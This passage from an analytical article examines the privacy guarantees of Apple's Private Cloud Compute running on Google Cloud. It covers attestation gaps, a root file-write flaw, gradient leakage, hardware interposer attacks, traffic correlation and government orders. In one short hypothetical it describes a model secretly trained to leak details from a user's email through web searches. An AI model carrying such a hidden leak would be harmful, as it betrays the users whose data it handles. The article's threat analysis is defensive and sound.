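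Selmanaj used the flaw to add a settings file that made the node send some of its logs to his server. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the logs recorded which app made each request, the type of task, response times and the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the prompt and answer. They did not contain the text of the prompts or answers. Selmanaj worked in Apple's research environment, which runs PCC software in a virtual machine on a Mac, so no real user's data was at risk.

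Attestation did not reveal the change because it covered the operating system and installed software packages, but not the files on the node's writable data volume, from which some services read their settings. The altered and clean nodes looked the same in every attestation field that Selmanaj could inspect, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026). Both vendors' chips would have signed the same accurate measurements, so a second root of trust would not have revealed the change either, and a ledger would still have listed the server as sound.

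Apple's design limits how long such a file can last. The Secure Enclave replaces the data volume's encryption keys whenever it restarts, which makes the old files unreadable. Selmanaj's file survived because the last stage of start-up restarts only the ordinary programs. An attacker would presumably have to repeat the attack after every full restart.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 6.5 out of 10 and says an attacker would need a privileged position on the network. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by improving how file paths are validated, and paid Selmanaj $150,000. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists that amount as the maximum reward for exposing sensitive information about users from such a position.

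It is unclear from the record whether attestation now covers the data volume. If it doesn't, another flaw that let an attacker write there could change a node's behaviour just as invisibly. Some settings are meant to be changeable, and the contents list captured by ConductAtlas includes a chapter on properties and assets that manage a node's behaviour while it runs. Measuring every setting would require a new log entry for each adjustment, so it may be more practical to ensure that no unmeasured setting can let user data leave the node.

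### Approved software and builds outsiders cannot reproduce

Software can also misuse a prompt without any tampering, if its developer wrote it to do so. In *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen built a small simulation of a photo-processing service on PCC and entered two programs in its public log. Both programs passed the simulated device's checks and returned identical files for 27 photographs, but one also kept a gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how to adjust a model after it processes an example.

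A gradient can contain the example itself. The simplest kind of layer in a model multiplies its input x by weights W and adds constants b. If δᵢ is the error signal for output i, the gradient consists of

δᵢ · xⱼ for each weight, and δᵢ for each constant

Dividing the first by the second gives xⱼ, the original input. Husain and Nguyen used about 48 KB of retained data to reconstruct, almost without error, the 64-by-64-pixel image the program had processed.

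The experiment does not suggest that Apple does this. Husain and Nguyen approved both programs themselves, whereas on the real PCC a reviewer could find the extra code in the published software. But the device's automatic check would not find it, so users depend on somebody reading each release carefully.

Apple makes PCC's code harder to read than it needs to be. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary that the processor runs. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same binary. A reviewer can then study the source, compile it, and confirm that the binary's hash matches the measurement in the attestation. Apple publishes PCC's binaries but only some of the source, and outsiders cannot reproduce the builds. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* adds that the binaries lack symbols, the names of functions and variables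 that would help a reader understand the code.

The blog flyingpenguin, in *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, makes the same complaint about PCC on Google Cloud, where nobody outside Apple can confirm that a node runs the published source. The criticism is fair, but reproducible builds would solve only part of the problem. Researchers can already examine the nodes' binaries, as Selmanaj did, and the unverified token signatures do not seem to come from a mismatch between source and binary. According to Help Net Security, the published source contains the signature check, but it is controlled by a setting that is off by default. Rebuilding the software would confirm that the check exists, but not whether it is switched on in Apple's live servers.

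Some companies will never publish their source code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes attesting to properties that an audit has established while the code stays private. This would give a device more information than a bare hash does, but the user would have to trust the audit because they couldn't repeat it.

### OpenPcc, an open design on ordinary hardware

*OpenPcc* (June 2026) describes a similar service that any company could run on commercially available servers. The paper criticises Apple's original design because Apple both runs the service and vouches for the hardware. The open-source prototype uses an Intel processor with TDX and one NVIDIA H100 GPU, and the paper says outsiders can rebuild the complete software image from public source code.

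Under OpenPcc, the service provider no longer vouches for its own machines, but users must place much of that trust in Intel instead. Intel's Trust Authority receives evidence from the processor and the GPU and signs one token that covers both. The user's client checks Intel's signature on this token but does not separately check NVIDIA's signature. Anyone who controlled Intel's signing service could therefore approve a false machine without compromising NVIDIA, so the design does not meet a two-vendor rule.

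The client's policy is also fairly permissive. It accepts processors that Intel rates as out of date, and the published list of checks does not include a chip identifier. Without one, an attacker could apparently run the approved software on their own server and pass the checks. The security analysis excludes side channels and assumes that an attacker cannot forge an Intel quote, an assumption the memory-bus attacks of 2025 contradict.

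The developers measured OpenPcc's overhead with Llama-3 8B, a small open model. They compared OpenPcc with the same serving software on the same machine with the confidential features switched off.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Obtaining a new attestation token | About 2.0 seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start |
| Checking the token on the client | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Extra delay before the answer begins | 6.7% (median of 16 workloads) |
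| Loss of speed while generating the answer | 3.8% (median) |

The delay increased most for short single prompts, by up to 29%, because they require little computation from the model. An attestation token lasts five minutes, and spreading the two-second attestation over 100 requests adds about 20 milliseconds to each. Until the token expires, however, the client relies on old evidence and would not notice a change in the node's state.

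*OpenPcc* cites THOR, a system that computes on encrypted prompts, so users do not need to trust the server's hardware with the plaintext. THOR produces about 0.2 tokens per second, while the OpenPcc prototype produced 88 for a single user. The two systems did not run the same test, but the size of the gap explains why companies accept the trust assumptions of confidential hardware. OpenPcc's figures may not hold for much larger models, because the prototype used a single GPU and so avoided the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs.

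## What the data-centre operator can still do

On Apple's own PCC servers, Apple both approves the software and owns the machines. On Google Cloud, Apple decides which software its devices will trust, but Google has the hardware, the buildings and a share in several other parts of the system. Google could deliberately misuse that position, an intruder could take over part of what Google controls, or a government could order Google to help.

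### Google's five roles

| Google's role | What a hostile operator could try | Main obstacle | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the machines | Misreport hardware, or switch machines off | The ledger, for hardware with its own keys | Nothing can force Google to keep a machine running |
| Controls the buildings | Tap memory or swap parts | Random routing of requests | No obstacle at the machine itself is independent of Google |
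| Makes the Titan chip | Sign false statements about the host's firmware | Another vendor's root of trust | The other chip must measure the same firmware |
| Co-developed the host software | Hide a flaw in the code | Public source code and Apple's approval | Reviewers may miss the flaw |
| Helped to build the models | Train a model to leak data in rare situations | Apple's testing, and limits on what a model can send out | A hash does not show what a model has learned |

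Apple's control of approved software protects well against one simple attack, in which Google replaces PCC's software with a version that logs prompts. Users' devices would reject that version's measurements. Google would instead have to forge the evidence or find a weakness in software that Apple has already approved.

The host software is supposed to be open to inspection. In their June post, Lugani and Narjala pointed readers to GitHub for Google's prompt-encryption tools, a different product, but did not say where to find the host software. Its openness can protect people only if outsiders can get the code and have a way to match it to the measurements.

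The models, which NVIDIA describes as custom-built by Apple and Google, have attracted less attention. A model cannot open a network connection by itself, but an agent turns some of the model's output into searches and calls to other tools. According to Apple's privacy notice, Apple Intelligence can search the web when a request needs current information. A model secretly trained to do so could put a detail from a user's email into such a search, and every chip in the server would still attest to the approved software.

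There is no evidence that Google has done this, and it would be a strange risk with such a large customer. The PCC Security Guide's contents list, as captured by ConductAtlas, includes private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record from an outside server without revealing which record was fetched. That should protect lookups in a prepared database, but it is unclear how much it could protect an open web search.

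### Physical access defeats more than one root

TEE.fail, one of the interposer attacks of 2025, works against Intel TDX. An outsider would have to get past Google's guards to use it, but Google already has physical access to the servers. Its control of Titan makes the problem worse.

Suppose the guest software needs approval from both Intel's and Google's roots of trust. Someone acting for Google could tap one server's memory, extract its Intel key, and misuse Titan to supply Google's approval. They would then control both roots without Intel's help. Against this attacker, requiring two vendors offers little protection beyond the difficulty of tapping a motherboard unnoticed.

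Non-targetability still limits what the attacker gains. The stolen key belongs to one listed processor, which should receive only a small share of any person's prompts. A few corrupt employees would therefore struggle to track a chosen user.

If Google decided as a company to install interposers, it could easily afford them. At $1,000 each, equipping 5,000 servers would cost $5 million. Keeping the work secret from the technicians, their managers and Apple would be much harder. Protection against Google as a company therefore rests largely on how many people it would have to involve and what it would lose if one of them talked.

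Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say that the design protects the path from the CPU to the GPU, but neither they nor Apple's June announcement confirms that PCC also encrypts the links between GPUs or between servers.

The evidence can identify the approved software, but it cannot rule out a tap on the memory bus. InfoQ therefore overstates the protection when it describes the service as cryptographic proof that no operator, including Google, can access the data at any point.

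### Side channels and patterns in the traffic

Apple defends against side-channel attacks mainly by including the host in the attested software, so a Google administrator cannot install a spying program without changing the measurements. Someone could still measure a server's power use with an instrument outside the machine.

Apple also tries to limit what an attacker gains from a bug. For each request, a separate process with a restricted view of the system reads the incoming network data. Apple restarts the shared inference software after a short time, so an intruder cannot stay in one copy indefinitely.

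Apple has not published the interval. Suppose the software handles two requests a second and restarts every ten minutes. An attacker who takes it over at a random moment keeps control for five minutes on average and could see about

2 × 300 = 600 requests

before having to repeat the attack. A restart every minute would reduce the figure to 60. Neither setting helps if the attacker can break in again immediately after each restart.

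Encryption also leaves the size and timing of messages visible. Google can presumably see when encrypted data reaches a machine, roughly how much arrives and how long the machine takes to answer. Because another company runs the relay, Google should not see the phone's network address. But a government that monitors the user's mobile network could compare the times at both ends.

Imagine that PCC receives 1,000 messages a second and that an observer can match times to within a window of 50 milliseconds. One message from the phone has about

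1,000 × 0.05 = 50

possible matches at the servers, which gives the observer little. A conversation is easier to follow. The guide's contents list describes an agent that works over a persistent connection and keeps limited information from one request to the next. If every other conversation produces a message about once every 20 seconds, the chance that a given one also matches the phone's second message is 0.05 / 20, or 1 in 400. The expected number of wrong matches falls to

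49 / 400 ≈ 0.12

so two messages would often be enough. The observer would learn that this person used PCC, for how long, and on which machine, but not what they wrote.

The calculation assumes that Google can tell the conversations apart. If the relay combines many users' messages in one encrypted stream, the comparison becomes harder. Dummy data and short random delays would also make it harder, but Apple mentioned neither in its June announcement.

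### Switching machines off

Google can stop running the PCC machines in its data centres, and no attestation scheme can prevent it. The Apple silicon servers would keep working, but Apple moved its most demanding tasks to Google partly because it needed more computing power. In July 2026 Apple warned investors that it depends on having enough computing resources while supply is constrained, and that it might not secure enough even with third-party cloud providers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple researchers turn idle Macs into a virtual GPU cloud with ‘Minions’*.

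A machine that is off cannot leak a prompt. A partial shutdown could still help an attacker, because it increases the share of compromised machines among those that remain. With 5 compromised machines in a fleet of 10,000, taking 9,000 sound machines out of service would raise the chance of reaching a compromised one from 1 in 2,000 to

5 / 1,000 = 1 / 200

To get an even chance, Google would have to leave only ten machines running, which Apple would almost certainly notice. Taking half the machines in one region offline overnight would be less conspicuous, but it would only double the chance. Apple could limit this attack by having devices or load balancers refuse requests when too few machines are available, though this would cause more outages. Apple has not said whether it does this.

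### False reports when a machine joins

Someone has to tell the ledger's keeper what is inside each server. Apple has not said who does this on Google Cloud. If the information comes from Google's own inventory, the ledger protects Google's account of the hardware from later changes but does not verify that the account was accurate to begin with.

Google could not easily lie about the processor or GPU, which have their own keys. It could more easily describe an altered memory module as an ordinary one, leave out an extra device on the motherboard, or fail to report a repair. Certificates of ownership would not prevent this, since Google would sign them itself. Apple would need its own staff, or inspectors independent of Google, to examine at least some of the machines.

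Virtual machines can also move to another server after the check. Lugani and Narjala announced that Google can now move running confidential virtual machines off one series of AMD-based servers during maintenance, without interrupting them or exposing their memory. PCC uses Intel processors, and nothing indicates that Google moves PCC's virtual machines this way. If it did, evidence collected before the move would describe the old server, so a verifier would have to check the new one against the ledger before sending more prompts.

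### Renting space and renting machines

Apple described the Google deployment as the first time it had extended PCC's privacy commitments to third-party data centres. That seems slightly too simple, because EY's audit of Apple's own fleet names three companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, that provide physical security and environmental safeguards for PCC. These are colocation companies, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers.

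Apple expects the three companies to follow fairly ordinary rules for physical access. An authorised person must approve access, and staff must review it every quarter. The companies must revoke it within 24 hours of deactivating an employee's or vendor's record. Electronic systems control the doors to server areas, and cameras record them. The companies keep the footage for 90 days unless a law or contract limits this, so it may be gone if someone discovers an implant a year later.

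EY did not evaluate whether any of these controls exist or work. Once a year, Apple obtains and reviews other auditors' reports on the three companies. This arrangement is common, but it means PCC's users rely on audits that EY did not repeat.

Still, a colocation company has much less power over PCC than Google does:

| | Rented space | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who guards the building | The colocation company | Google |
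| Who owns the servers | Apple | Google |
| Who makes the security chips | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Who develops the host software | Apple | Apple and Google |
| Who approves PCC software | Apple | Apple |

A corrupt employee of a colocation company could let an intruder into the room, but the intruder would still have to get into a sealed server with a tamper switch that Apple designed. In Google's data centres, opening a server may be part of a technician's normal job. Apple's statement makes more sense if "third-party data centers" means places where another company also supplies and runs the machines.

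### What a government order could obtain

InfoQ quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a defence and enterprise systems architect, who asked what happens when Google must comply with a government request that would not bind Apple. He added that Apple had fought such requests in court and that Google had a different history. The quotation includes no examples, but Apple did contest a US order in 2016 to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. The government withdrew its request before the courts settled the question.

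Neither Apple's announcement nor Google's two June posts mention government orders. Apple says it keeps complete control of PCC's software, and Google says the platform enforces PCC's rule against privileged access. These statements imply that Google has no readable prompts to hand over, but they don't address how either company would respond to an order to change the system.

An order for existing data would probably yield little if PCC works as described.

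| Who receives the order | What they might have | What they should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Sizes and times of encrypted traffic, hardware records, maintenance logs | Prompts, answers or users' network addresses |
| The relay company | A user's network address and connection times | Prompts or answers |
| Apple | The fact that an account obtained access to PCC | Prompts, or a link between the account and a request |
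| The user | Requests and conversations saved on the device | – |

The last row may matter most to an investigator, because police who can unlock the phone may not need to attack the servers. According to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*, users can export a report of the requests their phone has sent to PCC, and the new Siri app displays older conversations.

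A court can demand much more from an ordinary AI service that stores conversations. In the copyright suit brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats. A court cannot obtain old PCC prompts this way if the servers really delete them after answering.

A government might instead order a company to collect future prompts. Google would then have to tap its own machines or find a flaw in the approved software. To follow one suspect reliably, it would need access to a large share of the fleet and would capture many other people's prompts, which would be difficult to reconcile with an order limited to one person. Whether a court could require this depends on the country, the statute and the facts of the case, and no court seems to have publicly ruled on the question for a service like PCC.

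An order compelling Apple might be more useful than one compelling Google. Apple could approve a release that copies prompts, and users' devices would accept it. The release would have to appear in the public software log, so Apple could not hide its existence, but outsiders might not recognise its purpose in time. Sandhu's concern therefore matters most if Google can bypass the hardware protection. If it cannot, users depend more on how Apple responds to an order than on how Google does.

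A government can send officers into a building on its territory even if a foreign company owns the servers. Under a 2018 law, the United States can also require American providers to produce data they control abroad. Keeping prompts in a European data centre would therefore not remove Google from US jurisdiction, but Google still could not produce readable text it did not have.

### Where a request goes

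Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported in July that iOS 27 asks users for permission before features send data to Google Cloud, and that the change had already reached some apps on iOS 26. Users can refuse, but agreeing does not tell them which country will process the request.

InfoQ reported that Apple and Google had not disclosed the regions. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a post on Apple's developer forum, asks whether companies with regulated users can rely on documented data-residency rules or keep requests in a chosen region. It also asks what apps should do in the EU and China, where some features were unavailable at launch, and whether PCC's guarantees cover requests that Apple's software routes to outside AI providers. The thread contains no answer from Apple.

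A regional guarantee would weaken non-targetability, because an attacker could concentrate on the machines that serve that region. Regulated companies may still prefer the guarantee because it gives them a clearer legal position.

### What had appeared by December 2026

Outsiders can examine PCC on Apple silicon in some depth. With Apple's research tools, they can check that the software log is consistent, download the binaries for each release and start a release in a virtual machine on a Mac. They can also change and debug the software and send requests to demonstration models. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* tested the performance of the live PCC model, and its authors published their tools.

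Access to Apple's research environment has already helped improve security, since Selmanaj found his path traversal flaw there. But a Mac cannot reproduce the behaviour of a Google server with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and a Titan chip, so researchers need access to real machines to examine many of the new protections.

Apple made several promises about the Google version in June 2026. Public evidence that it has kept them is thin:

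| Promise | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Explain more at the Confidential Computing Summit | Done in the June keynote, with few details about the ledger |
| Publish all binaries | No public announcement of their release |
| Provide research tools for the Google version | No public announcement |
| Give researchers access to live nodes in research mode | No public announcement |
| Update the PCC Security Guide | Apple revised the guide, but no chapter title mentions Google Cloud or the hardware ledger |
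| Complete the protections over the summer | No public statement that Apple has finished |

Apple may have published some of this material without announcing it. The June announcement was the latest post about PCC on Apple's security research blog through 15 September. Converge Digest's report on the June keynote described research access in the future tense.

ConductAtlas records that Apple added 45 sentences to the guide's front page on 7 July and made a smaller change on 14 August. It classifies the July revision as expanded documentation, not a substantive change to PCC. The contents list alone cannot prove that the promised update is missing, because the chapters could contain details about Google's machines that their titles do not show.

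The unfinished protections are more urgent. NVIDIA said in June that Apple was already using its GPUs for confidential inference. By September, people with an iPhone 15 Pro or newer could join a waiting list for the new Siri, which Apple still labelled a beta. Users were therefore sending requests to PCC although there was no public list of which protections were active on Google's machines.

### Google's and Meta's own services

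Google offers a similar service, Private AI Compute, for its own products. In a technical brief, Google says that no one but the user, not even Google, can obtain the data. It also says the data stays in a protected environment based on a hardware root of trust unless the user intends it to leave or explicitly sends it elsewhere.

Google's promise for Private AI Compute resembles Apple's, but Google makes the AI chips, runs the data centres and approves the software. NCC Group (2025), the security company that audited Private AI Compute, noted that the system relies on proprietary hardware and is centralised on a Google platform called Borg Prime. Technical controls can make it hard for an employee or an intruder to read prompts, but they offer less protection if Google itself decides to change the system, because no other company has to approve the new software. To make such a change in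 PCC on Google Cloud, Google would need Apple's cooperation or a way around the hardware.

Google also plans to store information on the server so that assistants can continue a task across a person's devices, Pogorelec reported in September 2026 in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*. This is convenient, but stored memories last longer than a single request, so attackers and courts could seek them. Their safety would depend heavily on who can use the decryption keys.

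Meta's Private Processing, which lets WhatsApp users apply AI to their messages, concentrates control in the same way. Meta says that no one, including Meta and WhatsApp, can read the messages. Trail of Bits audited the service and found several ways the implementation fell short of that aim.

One flaw could let a malicious server identify users even though a relay hides their network addresses. Each phone encrypts its request with a public key that the service supplies, so the server could give every user a different key and identify the sender by which key the request needed. Publishing the keys in a log that everyone can compare would expose this, and Apple does so for PCC.

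Another flaw let an attacker reuse old attestation evidence. The attacker could take as long as they needed to physically extract a key from one machine, then use it to impersonate that machine inside Meta's network. Meta fixed this. Trail of Bits also rated the lack of reproducible builds as high severity, because a change to a single instruction could hide a backdoor. Meta has made some progress, but outsiders still could not reproduce every build at the end of 2025.

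These findings do not show that Private Processing is weaker than PCC on Google Cloud, since a published audit can make a service look worse by disclosing its faults. Google and Meta have each let an outside security company publish a technical assessment of their service. No comparable assessment of PCC on Google Cloud seems to have been published, and EY's audit covers only how Apple provisions its own servers.
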